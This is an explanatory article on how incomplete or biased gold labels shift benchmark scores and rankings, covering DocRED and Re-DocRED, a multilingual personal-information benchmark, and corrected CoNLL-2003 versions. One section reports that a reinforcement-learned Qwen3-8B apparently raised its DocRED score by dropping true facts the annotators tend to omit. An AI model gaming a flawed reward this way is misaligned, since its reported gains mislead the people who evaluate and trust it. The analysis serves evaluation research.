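One DocRED article describes the marriage of William Busac and Adelaide of Soissons. Suppose the gold labels contained only (William, spouse, Adelaide), and a system output this fact and then added the reverse, (Adelaide, spouse, William). The addition is correct, but the scorer would count it as an error because it isn't in the gold labels.

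| Gold | F1 before the repair | F1 after the repair |
|---|---|---|
| One direction | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Both directions | 0.67 | 1.00 |

DocRED has this gap in 6 of the 82 cases where the spouse rule applies.

Adding a batch of outputs raises pooled F1 if the share of them found in the gold labels is more than half the current F1, and deleting a batch raises it if the share is less than half. For a system with an F1 of 0.30, the threshold is 15 percent, so deleting a batch in which one in seven outputs is in the gold labels would raise its score. When facts are missing from the gold labels, true outputs are counted as false, which can bring a batch's share below the threshold so that deleting it raises F1.

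### The same outputs under two sets of labels

Sun had OpenAI's language model GPT-5.2 extract facts from the 998 articles using several methods. The simplest uses a single prompt for the facts, and another adds the rules to the prompt. In the constraint-feedback variant, a program also checks the model's first answer against the rules and lists missing or conflicting facts, which the model uses to revise its answer. Self-Refine, Reflexion and Chain-of-Verification are general methods in which a model reviews its own answer without a rule checker.

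Sun scored each method's outputs against DocRED and then scored the same outputs against Re-DocRED.

| Method | F1, DocRED | Rank | F1, Re-DocRED | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Refine | 0.3289 | 1 | 0.2721 | 5 |
| Reflexion | 0.3270 | 2 | 0.2768 | 4 |
| Rules in the prompt | 0.3043 | 3 | 0.2879 | 2 |
| Single pass | 0.2976 | 4 | 0.2855 | 3 |
| Constraint feedback | 0.2939 | 5 | 0.2960 | 1 |
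| Chain-of-Verification | 0.2873 | 6 | 0.2562 | 6 |

Nine of the 15 pairs reverse order, so Kendall's tau is −0.2. Between MultiWOZ 2.1 and 2.4 it was 0.57.

To test the gaps, Sun randomly swapped pairs of methods' outputs, article by article, and counted how often this produced a gap as large as the real one. Constraint feedback trails Self-Refine by 0.035 under DocRED and leads it by 0.024 under Re-DocRED, and gaps this large would almost never arise by chance (p = 0.0002 for each). Its lead of 0.0105 over the single pass under Re-DocRED is less certain, because the p-value of 0.011 is above the threshold of 0.0071 that Sun set to allow for seven comparisons. So there is good evidence that constraint feedback and Self-Refine changed order, but only weak evidence that constraint feedback is better than the single pass.

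The prompts for the general methods also used different worked examples from the prompts for constraint feedback. This makes it harder to say why one method beats another on either set of labels, but it can't explain why the ranking reversed, because the outputs were the same for both sets of labels.

### What each method deleted and added

Self-Refine's second pass reduced the total number of outputs from 15,825 to 10,447. The next table shows how many of its edits involved facts in the gold annotations and how the edits changed F1.

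| Edit | In DocRED | Effect on F1 | In Re-DocRED | Effect on F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Refine: deletions | 14.1% | +0.0093 | 31.2% | −0.0513 |
| Self-Refine: additions made unprompted | 18.0% | +0.0046 | 38.8% | +0.0280 |
| Self-Refine: fewer unusable outputs | – | +0.0131 | – | +0.0057 |
| Constraint feedback: additions named by the checker | 13.9% | −0.0002 | 43.2% | +0.0041 |

The break-even point for Self-Refine's deletions was 15.1 percent under DocRED and 14.5 percent under Re-DocRED. Under DocRED, the share of deleted facts that were true was just below that point, so Self-Refine seemed to be removing errors. Under Re-DocRED, the share was almost a third, far above break-even. The checker's additions, by contrast, fell just short of break-even under DocRED and were well above it under Re-DocRED.

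Almost half of Self-Refine's gain under DocRED came from better formatting rather than better extraction, and had little to do with either kind of edit. The scorer counts an output as wrong if it can't match the names to entities in the article, and the second pass reduced the number of these outputs from 1,629 to 575.

Constraint feedback rose to first place mostly by keeping its first answers. It ran a second pass on only 295 of the 998 articles, which raised its F1 under Re-DocRED by 0.0053. Before any revision, it scored 0.2907 and Self-Refine scored 0.2894, so the final gap came mainly from how much Self-Refine deleted when it revised.

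Self-Refine's final answers are still more precise than constraint feedback's under Re-DocRED, with 58.7 percent of Self-Refine's in the gold labels against 48.3 percent for constraint feedback. Self-Refine's recall is lower, at 17.7 percent against 21.3 percent, and a short list lowers F1 more when the gold list is long. Someone who wanted a short, reliable list of facts might reasonably choose Self-Refine despite the new ranking.

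Sun also ran the methods on DWIE, another benchmark for the same task, whose gold labels satisfy its rules in almost 98 percent of cases. Self-Refine again deleted many true facts, which made up 48 percent of its deletions, and its F1 fell by 0.026. This supports the Re-DocRED result with a separate set of articles and labels. But constraint feedback did no better than Self-Refine, scoring 0.644 to 0.647. Also asking for written reasoning in the prompt raised the constraint feedback score to 0.694. The best result, 0.711, came from asking the model once and applying the rules to its answer with a script. This cost less than a third as much as constraint feedback with reasoning.

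The script's additions were counted as correct about as often as the model's own outputs under the DWIE and Re-DocRED gold labels, but only about 70 percent as often under DocRED's. That figure was nearly the same for GPT-5.2 and for Qwen3-8B, a much weaker model, so the gap probably comes from DocRED's gold labels.

### Re-DocRED's changes to the entities

Re-DocRED also changes the entities, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of missing facts. DocRED sometimes lists two names for one thing as separate entities, and Tan and colleagues merged 102 such pairs in the evaluation articles. Merging can raise a system's score, because an ambiguous name may now point to one entity. It can also lower the score, because two outputs that used to be different facts may become duplicates, which Sun's scorer counts as errors.

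The number of unusable outputs gives a rough measure of the effect of the entity changes. Self-Refine's first pass had 1,629 unusable outputs under DocRED but 1,308 under Re-DocRED, although the outputs were identical. New relation labels could not have caused that difference, so the entity changes must have. The number of matches in the same pass rose from 4,241 to 7,302, a change about ten times as large, so missing facts are probably the main reason for the reversal. Sun considers the entity changes harmless to the conclusions but does not adjust for them. Mapping Re-DocRED's new facts back onto DocRED's original entities would separate the two effects.

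### A training gain that exploited the gaps

Incomplete gold labels can also mislead during training. Sun trained Qwen3-8B to output the gold facts for 1,189 DocRED articles, then trained it further with reinforcement learning, in which the model produces several answers and training favours those that earn a higher reward. Agreement with the gold labels made up 70 percent of the reward, and the rest was for obeying the rules and using the right format.

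| Qwen3-8B | F1, DocRED | F1, Re-DocRED |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.4066 | 0.3392 |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.4313 | 0.3339 |
| Change | +0.025 | −0.005 |

The gain under DocRED is statistically clear, but the small loss under Re-DocRED could be due to chance (p = 0.16). After reinforcement learning, the model output 18 percent fewer facts. About 20 percent of the facts it dropped are true under Re-DocRED, where the break-even point was 17 percent. A plausible explanation is that the model learned which true facts DocRED's annotators tend to leave out and stopped reporting them.

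Two other training results pointed the same way under both sets of labels. Reinforcement learning improved the score of a version of the model that had also learned to write out its reasoning, by 0.010 under DocRED and 0.014 under Re-DocRED. Before reinforcement learning, the version trained on facts alone scored higher than the reasoning version, by 0.075 under DocRED and 0.080 under Re-DocRED. On DWIE, another dataset, reinforcement learning raised both precision and recall and reduced the number of outputs by only 1.7 percent.

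The evidence on training is weaker than the evidence on GPT-5.2's outputs. Sun lost the DocRED training records in a hardware failure and copied the scores from logs. Each average comes from three reinforcement-learning runs that started from the same trained model, so the runs don't show how much the results would vary if the first stage of training were repeated.

### What the rules can and cannot find

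Only 1,547 of the 22,754 facts that Re-DocRED added (6.8 percent) follow from Sun's ten rules. Sun calculated this share to rule out a circular result. If Tan and colleagues had used the same rules to add the missing facts, Re-DocRED would favour a method that follows those rules.

The 6.8 percent understates how much of Re-DocRED came from rules of some kind. Tan and colleagues' scripts, at about 6.7 facts per article, would account for roughly 30 percent of the additions. Much of the difference probably comes from their rule linking "country" to "located in", which Sun's screening rejected. "Located in" gained 6,649 facts, more than any other relation, and Sun's rules imply only 10.8 percent of them. The overlap that could favour constraint feedback is therefore limited, although the ten rules imply every added fact for some relations, such as spouse and sibling.

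Sun's screening also makes the closure-defect rate look better than it should. A rule passes only if the gold labels are mostly consistent with it, so the relations with the largest gaps are the most likely to drop out of the audit. DocRED includes the matching "located in" fact for 81.6 percent of its "contains" facts, but the matching "contains" fact for only 40.3 percent of its "located in" facts. The two rules are equally sound as logic, and Sun attributes the asymmetry to annotation practice. Only the rule that infers "located in" from "contains" passed, so the audit leaves out the larger gap.

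The estimate of how many facts Re-DocRED is missing depends heavily on the choice of rules. *Re2-DocRED* (Heng, Tong and Wong, 2026) used a larger set, including some rules that Sun's screening rejects. These rules alone added 9,614 facts to Re-DocRED's development and test sets, an increase of 28 percent, whereas Sun's rules find 0.257 percent missing. Some of the additional rules are debatable. For example, inferring "located in" from "country" is natural for a town but less so for an orchestra. Still, a low closure-defect rate doesn't show that a benchmark is complete.

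Rules can also reveal problems that new facts introduce. Some relations, such as a person's date of birth, should have only one value. Excluding apparent conflicts such as "1953" and "March 1953", Sun found 17 cases with more than one value in DocRED and 61 in Re-DocRED. Relative to the number of gold facts, the rate rose from about 0.14 to 0.18 percent. Some of these cases may be errors in the new annotations and others may be legitimate exceptions, so someone would have to read the articles to tell them apart.

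Rules can improve training data even though they are incomplete. *Ontology-Driven Structural Regularization for Document-Level Relation Extraction* (2026) used rules to correct DocRED's automatically labelled training set. The four models trained on the corrected labels gained 0.012 to 0.043 F1 on Re-DocRED's development set.

Heng and colleagues built their largest test set from DocGNRE, an earlier extension of the Re-DocRED test set. They had language models propose and filter further facts. Five people then checked each remaining proposal, and the researchers kept it only if all five approved. They also applied the rules, which brought the test set to 29,268 facts, compared with 17,448 in Re-DocRED. AutoRE, a model trained on Re-DocRED, has a recall of 48.3 percent on the Re-DocRED test set and 29.8 percent on this one, while its precision rises slightly, from 65.6 to 68.6 percent.

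The order of two other models, REBEL and TaG, also reverses. REBEL's F1, calculated from the published precision and recall, is 1.7 points higher than TaG's on the Re-DocRED test set and 1.1 points lower on the largest one. But REBEL's precision falls from 57.6 to 43.1 percent between the two sets. Adding gold facts cannot lower precision if the outputs stay the same and precision is pooled over the test set, so some other difference in the outputs or the scoring must have contributed to the reversal.

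## A personal-information benchmark: a default rule that favoured one annotator

DocRED's gold annotations left out true facts, which favoured cautious methods. In a benchmark for finding personal information, the bias came from merging two annotators' labels. Where the annotators disagreed, the merge usually kept the first annotator's version, so the gold labels were partly copied from one of the outputs later scored against them.

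The benchmark has 24,939 prompts in Hindi, Portuguese, Polish, Swedish, Chinese and Arabic. A system has to mark every span of text that could identify someone and give its type, such as a name, phone number or address. In October 2026, Kulshreshtha and colleagues used the project's annotation record to measure how much the choice of gold labels changes a score.

### Four sets of labels and a default

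The record contains four labellings:

- Annotator A and annotator B labelled the prompts independently. These are two passes over the data, not necessarily two people, because the record doesn't identify who did the work.
- The delivered gold is the merged version that the benchmark shipped.
- The reviewer gold comes from experts who independently re-annotated a sample of the prompts.

Annotators can easily disagree about where a span starts or ends. In one of the paper's invented examples, a note begins "Dr. Anna Berg phoned". One annotator marks "Dr. Anna Berg" as the name and the other marks "Anna Berg", and both choices are reasonable. But if the gold labels contain the longer span, strict matching counts the second annotator's choice as one wrong span and one missing span.

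A third pass decided the label for some disagreements. For the rest, the delivered gold labels kept annotator A's version in 98.7 percent of cases. This default settled 10.6 percent of the prompts, and the project had not documented it.

*Scalable multilingual PII annotation for responsible AI in LLMs* (Meena, Skubisz and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper from the same company, may explain why so many disagreements never reached a third person. It describes a very similar pipeline, though neither paper says the data are the same. If two annotators agreed on at least 85 percent of a prompt's labels, the project could accept the prompt without review. In the main phase, reviewers saw only 10 to 15 percent of the data. A prompt accepted at 90 percent agreement still has some disputed labels, and software has to choose between them.

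Counting how often the gold labels exactly match each annotator's labels is a simple way to check a merging rule for bias. On the 2,628 prompts that also have reviewer gold labels, the delivered gold labels matched annotator A's on 83.4 percent and annotator B's on 76.1 percent. They matched A's more often in all six languages, with the gap ranging from 2.7 percentage points in Polish to 12.9 in Swedish.

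An uneven match does not prove that the rule is at fault, because one annotator may be better. Even majority voting, which is not designed to favour any annotator, can produce labels that fit some annotators badly. *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets*, a 2021 paper, found that the majority labels in a sentiment dataset had very low agreement with about a third of the annotators. Here, however, the reviewer gold matched A and B equally often, on 70.5 percent of prompts each, so A was probably not much closer than B to what an independent expert would have marked.

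### How far the two scores moved

Kulshreshtha and colleagues treated A's and B's labels as the outputs of two systems. They scored both using pooled F1, first against the delivered gold and then against the reviewer gold.

A's F1 was 91.62 under the delivered gold and 86.67 under the reviewer gold, a difference of 4.95 points (95 percent interval 3.23 to 6.27). B's F1 was 88.79 and 86.79 respectively, a difference of 2.00 points (0.26 to 3.37). The intervals come from a paired bootstrap that resampled whole prompts, because labels within one prompt are not independent.

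B's score fell too because the delivered gold also contains many of B's labels. When A and B agreed, their shared label normally became the gold label, even if an expert would have chosen a different one. The default rule gave A a further advantage on the prompts where they disagreed.

The next table shows how much higher each score was under the delivered gold, and A's lead over B under each gold.

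| Language | A's score, difference | B's score, difference | A's lead, delivered gold | A's lead, reviewer gold | Change in lead (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 7.55 | 2.28 | 3.97 | −1.30 | 5.27 (2.64 to 8.05) |
| Portuguese | 4.67 | 0.26 | 4.59 | 0.18 | 4.42 (2.53 to 6.45) |
| Polish | 3.61 | 2.25 | −1.46 | −2.82 | 1.37 (−0.67 to 3.63) |
| Swedish | 0.78 | −2.75 | 4.47 | 0.94 | 3.53 (0.80 to 6.58) |
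| Chinese | 7.06 | 6.04 | 1.75 | 0.73 | 1.02 (−0.87 to 2.80) |
| Arabic | 5.62 | 3.17 | 3.20 | 0.75 | 2.45 (−0.17 to 5.38) |
| All six | 4.95 | 2.00 | 2.83 | −0.12 | 2.95 (1.97 to 3.87) |

The largest shift in a single score was A's 7.55 points in Hindi. Under a more lenient matching rule, the overall shifts were somewhat smaller, at 3.91 points for A and 1.08 for B, but the change in A's lead was almost the same, at 2.84 points.

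The sample may understate these shifts. A and B agreed more on its prompts than on the whole benchmark (84.5 against 79.6 F1), and easier prompts leave less room for gold labels to differ. The project's records describe the sample as random, but Kulshreshtha and colleagues could not verify this.

### The interaction test

The last column of the table is the interaction, which measures how much the choice of gold changes the comparison between the two outputs:

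interaction = (A's lead under the delivered gold) − (A's lead under the reviewer gold)

The overall interaction is 2.83 − (−0.12) = 2.95, which is also A's shift minus B's (4.95 − 2.00). It would be zero if changing the gold labels had moved both scores equally.

Comparing two significance tests is not a substitute for this calculation. A's overall lead is significant under the delivered gold and not significant under the reviewer gold, but this doesn't establish that the gold changed the result. One estimate can be just significant and the other just short of significance when there is little evidence of a difference between them.

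Gelman (2005), in *the difference*, gives an example with two independent experiments. One finds an effect of 25 with a standard error of 10, which is clearly significant. The other finds an effect of 10 with the same standard error, which is not. The difference between the effects is 15, with a standard error of √(10² + 10²), or about 14.1, so it could easily be due to chance. Researchers often mistakenly conclude that two effects differ because only one is significant. *Reporting and misreporting of sex differences in the biological sciences* cites a review of 520 neuroscience articles that found this mistake in about half of those whose design called for an interaction test.

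In Polish, B leads A by 1.46 points under the delivered gold, which is not significant, and by 2.82 points under the reviewer gold, which is. The interaction is only 1.37 points and its interval includes zero, so the shortcut of comparing the two significance results would mislead here by suggesting that the gold mattered.

The direct test can also be more sensitive than the two separate ones. Unlike Gelman's independent experiments, the two leads in the table come from the same outputs on the same prompts, so the bootstrap can pair them. In Arabic, the intervals for the two leads are 9.6 and 8.7 points wide. The paired interval for their difference is 5.6 points wide, compared with about 13 if the leads were independent.

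Kulshreshtha and colleagues ran 14 of these tests, covering six languages and the total under two matching rules, and adjusted the p-values for the number of tests. The interactions for Hindi, Portuguese and the total remained significant, with adjusted p-values below 0.01. The interactions for the other four languages were not significant at the 0.05 level.

### Hindi and Swedish

Hindi is the only language in which the leader clearly changes under both matching rules. A's lead is 3.97 points under the delivered gold and −1.30 under the reviewer gold. The interval for the second figure runs from −4.39 to 1.55, so B may not be ahead. Kulshreshtha and colleagues therefore claim only that the gold significantly changes the comparison, not that the lead significantly reverses. The interaction of 5.27 points supports this claim. They treat the overall lead of −0.12 as a tie.

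The sign change in Hindi held under four ways of handling duplicate prompts. For 10 duplicated Chinese items and one Arabic item, the reviewer's labels were identical to one annotator's and had nothing in common with the other's. Under one policy, keeping these items made the Chinese ranking appear to reverse. The final analysis excludes all 22 affected rows, 0.8 percent of the sample.

In Swedish, the apparent exception, A's score differs by only 0.78 points between the two golds. Kulshreshtha and colleagues point out that the Swedish reviewer gold also favours A, matching A's labels on 71.3 percent of prompts and B's on 66.0 percent. Swapping one gold for the other does not reveal a bias that both share.

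This explanation is only partly convincing. The interval for A's Swedish shift runs from −7.42 to 6.58, so the data can't rule out a shift as large as the overall one. A's lead also shrank by 3.53 points in Swedish, more than it did overall. The interval for that change excludes zero, although the adjusted p-value is 0.08. B scored 2.75 points higher under the reviewer gold, so A's small shift alone doesn't reflect how much the lead changed. The Swedish result is therefore weak evidence that the choice of gold didn't matter there.

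The match rates are a better guide to which comparisons changed. The delivered gold favoured A more than the reviewer gold did, by 8.7 points in Portuguese, 8.4 in Arabic, 8.3 in Hindi, 7.6 in Swedish, 6.5 in Chinese and 3.6 in Polish. The first four languages also have the four largest interactions. With only six languages this could be a coincidence, but it is what one would expect if the merging default caused the changes.

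### Is the effect just self-scoring?

Scoring annotator A against gold labels that include many of A's own is circular. Kulshreshtha and colleagues treat this circularity as the cause of their result, not as a flaw to remove. But the choice between two sets of gold labels might not have changed the comparison if the merging rule had been neutral.

To find out, they repeated the analysis on the 135 prompts where the delivered gold copies neither annotator exactly. A's lead fell to −0.09 points and the interaction to 0.10. We would expect this from self-scoring, but the sample is too small to confirm it. The interval for the interaction, −2.81 to 2.94, ends just below the full-data estimate of 2.95. These prompts are also unusual, since the gold matches at least one annotator on most prompts. They call the check inconclusive and do not claim that the interaction would persist under a neutral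 rule.

### What this says about models

Both scored outputs are human annotation passes, and nobody has measured how much this benchmark's choice of gold would change language models' scores. A and B worked from the same guidelines for the same company, so their outputs may resemble each other more than those of two separately developed models. But a model's output, unlike A's, would not normally have been copied into the gold. The default could still favour a model that happened to draw boundaries as A did, for example by including titles in names.

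Copying can affect the scores of automatic systems when people make the gold annotations by correcting a system's output. Berzak, Huang and colleagues tested this in *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* (2016) with two parsers, programs that work out a sentence's grammatical structure. Trained annotators made three sets of gold annotations for the same 360 sentences, one by hand and one by correcting each parser's output. The scores below are the percentage of words that each parser attached to the right word with the right grammatical relation.

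| Gold | Turbo parser | RBG parser |
|---|---|---|
| Made by hand | 82.29 | 82.05 |
| Corrected from Turbo's output | 89.16 | 84.86 |
| Corrected from RBG's output | 84.42 | 87.87 |

The parsers tied on the hand-made gold labels, and each won by more than three points on the gold labels made by correcting its own output. The cause is anchoring, the tendency of annotators to accept a plausible suggestion. The corrected labels were also worse. Where they differed from the hand-made labels, judges who did not know which was which usually preferred the hand-made ones.

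Anchoring raises language models' scores too. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had crowdworkers label the themes in excerpts from community conversations, with or without a model's suggestions. Scoring the models against labels made with their own suggestions raised F1 by about 0.32 for GPT-4 and 0.35 for Llama 3.1. These experiments show that gold labels can favour a model that helped to make them, but they don't show how a merging default would affect the scores of models that had no part in the annotation.

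### When a merging default hardly matters

A default rule can do harm only on the items it decides. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found another undocumented default in ChaosNLI, a dataset in which 100 people judged how each pair of sentences relates. When two labels tied for first place, the code kept whichever it had counted first. Only 28 of the 3,000 items Kohli used were tied, and switching all 28 to the other label changed the accuracy of a panel of nine language models by at most 0.7 points.

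*Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation* (2026) combined labels from 11 language models and broke ties alphabetically. That rule is arbitrary but documented, and it applied to 0.44 percent of items. The personal-information benchmark had two annotators, so every disagreement was a tie, and its default rule settled about 24 times as large a share of items.

Even a well-documented majority vote can make rankings unstable if annotators disagree a lot. In *STABLEVAL*, Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues (2026) repeatedly dropped some annotators and checked whether the ranking of systems stayed the same. On MT-Bench, where people compared answers from six chatbots and were unanimous on only 16.6 percent of items, majority voting gave the least stable rankings of the three merging methods tested. On ConvAbuse, where annotators were unanimous on 78.4 percent of items, all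 three methods gave the same ranking every time. However, ConvAbuse compares only two systems, so only one pair could have changed places.

### Types that disappeared in the merge

The personal-information project also merged its 25 label types into 17 before release. National identity numbers, tax identifiers and India's permanent account numbers all became "tax number". According to an internal analysis, annotators often confused two of these types. After the merge, two annotators who had chosen different types from this group appeared to agree.

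The original scoring code also made partial matches almost impossible, because it located each predicted span by searching for the exact text. It was supposed to report partial matches separately from exact ones, but the two metrics were identical in all 24 sets of results that Kulshreshtha and colleagues checked.

### The reference-sensitivity band

Kulshreshtha and colleagues propose that benchmarks publish a reference-sensitivity band next to each headline score. This is the amount by which changing the gold alone moved scores on that benchmark, taken at the top of its confidence interval. It can be computed from stored outputs and at least two defensible golds:

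1. Score each output against both golds and subtract one score from the other.
2. Use a paired bootstrap to get a 95 percent interval for each difference.
3. Take the largest difference over the whole benchmark and report the upper end of its interval.

The largest difference is A's 4.95 points, and the upper end of its interval is 6.27, so the band is 6.3 points. Under the lenient matching rule, the band is 5.2 points. A project that has kept its individual annotators' labels can do this calculation without any new annotation, by using those labels as alternative gold labels for scoring models.

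The band is descriptive, not a significance threshold. Self-scoring and choosing the largest shift after seeing them all both widen it. Using B's shift instead of A's gives a band of only 3.4 points. Every lead between A and B under the delivered gold is smaller than 6.3 points, but the leads in Hindi, Portuguese and Swedish are larger than 3.4. These figures are also specific to this benchmark, and one with a neutral merging rule might have a much narrower band.

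The interaction is more useful than the band for comparing systems, because a shift common to both systems cancels out. In Chinese, changing the gold moved A by 7.06 points and B by 6.04, two of the largest shifts in the table, but A's lead changed by only 1.02. A band based on those scores would make the comparison look much more fragile than it was. Kulshreshtha and colleagues recommend publishing how much the scores and the margin moved, with a direct test of the interaction.

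## CoNLL-2003: several corrected versions of one test set

Named entity recognition is the task of finding the names in a text and sorting them by type. Between 2019 and 2024, different research groups released at least five corrected versions of the English labels in CoNLL-2003, the task's best-known benchmark. All five fix mistakes, but their labels also differ from one another, partly because two of the versions changed the rules for what counts as correct.

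*Introduction to the CoNLL-2003 Shared Task* (Tjong Kim Sang and De Meulder, 2003) presented the benchmark as a competition with 16 entrants. In "U.N. official Ekeus heads for Baghdad", a system should mark "U.N." as an organisation, "Ekeus" as a person and "Baghdad" as a location. A fourth type, miscellaneous, covers other names, including events and adjectives such as "Italian". The texts are Reuters news stories from 1996, and the 231 test articles contain 5,648 labelled names. Annotators in Antwerp labelled the texts by hand, mostly following guidelines from the Message Understanding Conferences (MUC), an earlier series of competitions. The metric is pooled F1, and a name counts as correct only if both its type and its exact boundaries match the gold label.

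### Mistakes in the original labels

*Identifying Incorrect Labels in the CoNLL-2003 Corpus* (Reiss, Xu and colleagues, 2020) found 421 labelling errors in the test set. The original labels mark Antwerp as an organisation in a report about "smuggled heroin from Turkey to Antwerp", mark "Wednesday" as an organisation elsewhere, and cut off the name of the skier Ingeborg Helen Markein after "Helen". A system with an F1 of 93, about the best at the time, makes roughly 400 errors on the test set, about as many as the labels themselves contained.

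Some mistakes come from the software that split the articles into sentences. One break falls inside "National Basketball Association", so a system cannot mark the whole name. Rueda, Álvarez Mellado and Lignos (2024), in *CoNLL#*, found a similar break in the headlines of 43 of the 59 test articles that consist of sports results. Sport accounts for 101 of the 231 test articles, so rules for labelling teams strongly affect the score.

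### How the five versions came about

Wang, Shang and colleagues (2019) created CoNLL++ in *CrossWeigh*. They hired five annotators, had two of them check every test sentence against the original guidelines, and corrected 186 sentences, or 5.4 percent. Fu, Liu and colleagues (2020) made a smaller revision, ReCoNLL, in *Rethinking Generalization of Neural Models*. They looked for names whose test label rarely or never appeared with the same name in the training set, and fixed the errors by hand.

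Reiss and colleagues built CoNLL-CODAIT by checking where models disagreed with the gold labels. They compared the labels with the outputs of the 16 original entrants and of two groups of 17 models that they trained themselves. They kept their own models weak because a very accurate model would have reproduced the labels they wanted to question. The comparison flagged 3,182 names, of which 850 were labeled incorrectly, and the reviewers noticed another 470 errors nearby.

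CleanCoNLL (Rücker and Akbik, 2023) starts from CoNLL-CODAIT and adds entity links, which connect each name to the Wikipedia page of the thing it refers to. Most of these links came from an existing dataset built on the same articles. A program then derived each name's type from the page's category, so a link to a football club gives "organisation". To check consistency, Rücker and Akbik split the distinct names into 20 batches and, for each batch, trained a model only on sentences containing none of its names. The model had to label those names from context because it couldn't have memorised their labels. Over three rounds, Rücker and Akbik reviewed the cases where a model's prediction differed from the gold label.

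CoNLL# returns to the original guidelines. Rueda and colleagues compared the first three corrected versions, resolved their disagreements, and fixed boundary errors that all three had missed.

| Version | Parts changed | Labels changed | Boundaries changed in the test set | Guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoNLL++ | test | 309 words | none | kept |
| ReCoNLL | test, 14 training sentences | 105 words in the test set | 10 sentence breaks | no stated change |
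| CoNLL-CODAIT | all | 565 words in the test set; 1,320 names in all | 68 sentence and word breaks | changed |
| CleanCoNLL | all | 9.4% of names in the test set; 7.0% in all | those of CoNLL-CODAIT and some more word breaks | changed |
| CoNLL# | test | 457 words | about 70 sentence breaks, 32 word breaks | kept |

The corrected versions have not converged. Rueda and colleagues count 565 words in the test set on which CoNLL-CODAIT differs from the original, and 599 on which it differs from ReCoNLL, so the two corrected versions differ more from each other than either does from the original. The two newest versions, CleanCoNLL and CoNLL#, differ on 622 words.

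### One headline, two corrections

The test set's first headline reads "Soccer - Japan get lucky win, China in surprise defeat". The original annotation labels Japan a location and China a person. CoNLL++ labels both as locations, and CoNLL-CODAIT labels both as organisations. A system that outputs "location" for both names would therefore get both right on CoNLL++, one right on the original test set and neither right on CoNLL-CODAIT, while a system that outputs "organisation" for both would be right only on CoNLL-CODAIT.

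| Labels | Japan | China | X, correct | Y, correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | location | person | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| CoNLL++ | location | location | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| CoNLL-CODAIT | organisation | organisation | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |

China is not a person under any guidelines, so removing that label is a correction. The choice between location and organisation depends on convention. The MUC guidelines label a country's name as a location even when it refers to the national team, but label a city's name as an organisation when it refers to a local club. CoNLL++ and CoNLL# keep this distinction. CoNLL-CODAIT and CleanCoNLL mostly drop it and label both kinds of team as organisations, which is simpler and arguably closer to the meaning. But this makes Japan's label, which was correct under the old rule, an error.

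Critics of a corrected version can easily mistake a change of convention for an error. Wang and Mueller (2022), in *Detecting Label Errors in Token Classification Data*, estimated that about 8 percent of CoNLL-CODAIT's corrections are wrong, and this headline is one of their examples. They treated CoNLL++ as correct, so their estimate probably includes some changes of convention. However, *Annotation Error Detection* (2022) found that a few corrections did introduce new errors, such as changing "United Nations" from an organisation to a location.

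A new convention can also create inconsistencies if annotators apply it to only some cases. In fixtures such as "Calgary at Boston", the original labels almost always make the first team an organisation and the second a location. Wang and colleagues kept these labels because they were consistent. CoNLL-CODAIT changes Boston to an organisation but leaves New York as a location in "LA Clippers at New York".

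The number of labels that a version changes depends heavily on such choices. CleanCoNLL first derived types from Wikipedia links, which made "Italian" in "Italian team mate" an organisation because the link led to Italy's football team. It then differed from the original on 14.9 percent of labels. When Rücker and Akbik restored the original rule that such adjectives are miscellaneous, the figure fell to 7.0 percent. They released both sets of labels, since either rule can be useful.

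### Scores rise or fall, but the order barely changes

| Corrected version | Systems | How they were compared | Change in F1, points | Pairs that swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoNLL++ | 6 | trained on original labels | +0.8 to +1.2 | 0 of 15 |
| ReCoNLL | 4 | retrained | +0.8 to +0.9 | 0 of 6 |
| CoNLL-CODAIT | 16 | outputs from 2003 re-scored | −0.2 to −1.3 | 3 of 120 |
| CoNLL# | 3 | trained on original labels | +2.3 to +2.7 | 0 of 3 |
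| CleanCoNLL | 4 | retrained | +1.4 to +3.2 | 1 of 6 |

Reiss and colleagues write that the ranking of the 16 entrants did not change, but three pairs swap places in their published scores. Those pairs were 0.11 to 0.38 points apart on the original labels, well within the margins of roughly 0.7 to 0.9 points that the competition reported for many scores. Kendall's tau between the original and corrected rankings is 0.95, compared with −0.2 for the methods Sun re-scored on DocRED.

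The old outputs probably lost points on CoNLL-CODAIT because the entrants had learned the old convention for national teams and had worked with the faulty sentence and word breaks, which Reiss and colleagues had to adjust in the outputs before scoring. Three newer systems trained on the original labels also scored lower on the corrected test set. After retraining on corrected labels, all three scored higher on it than they originally had on the old test set.

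Rücker and Akbik's comparison shows how much one system's score can vary between versions. They trained each system on labels from the same version they tested it on, except for CoNLL++, which has no training labels of its own.

| System | Original | CoNLL++ | CoNLL-CODAIT | CleanCoNLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLERT | 93.94 | 95.28 | 94.32 | 96.98 |
| Biaffine | 93.84 | 95.00 | 94.34 | 97.08 |
| ACE | 93.56 | 94.77 | 93.48 | 95.89 |
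| Flair | 92.77 | 93.75 | 92.92 | 94.21 |

Only FLERT and Biaffine swap places, and they are 0.1 points apart on both the original labels and CleanCoNLL. On the original labels, that gap is smaller than the variation between training runs, so the lead may not have been real. The gap between FLERT and Flair changes more clearly, growing from 1.2 points to 2.8.

FLERT's score varies by as much as 3 points between versions, so no column in this table is the single clean score. For comparison, the best published score on the original labels rose by only 4.6 points between 2003 and 2020. Choosing CleanCoNLL because it has the fewest errors also means accepting its conventions, such as labelling airports as organisations, even in "the flight to Atlanta". Someone who wants to find every place in a text might reasonably prefer other labels.

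### From 47 percent to 6 percent

Rücker and Akbik trained FLERT on each version and sampled 100 of its errors from each. Two experts then judged whether each error was real. On the original labels, 47 percent of the sampled errors were correct predictions where the gold label was wrong. The share was 31 percent on CoNLL-CODAIT and 6 percent on CleanCoNLL.

The scores fit this finding. FLERT falls 6.06 points short of a perfect F1 on the original labels. If 47 percent of that shortfall were due to bad labels, its true score would be about 96.8, close to the 96.98 it scores on CleanCoNLL. But the experts had also made CleanCoNLL, as Rücker and Akbik acknowledge, and would naturally judge by their own conventions. Each share is also uncertain because the samples contained only 100 items, and the 47 percent could be off by about 10 points either way.

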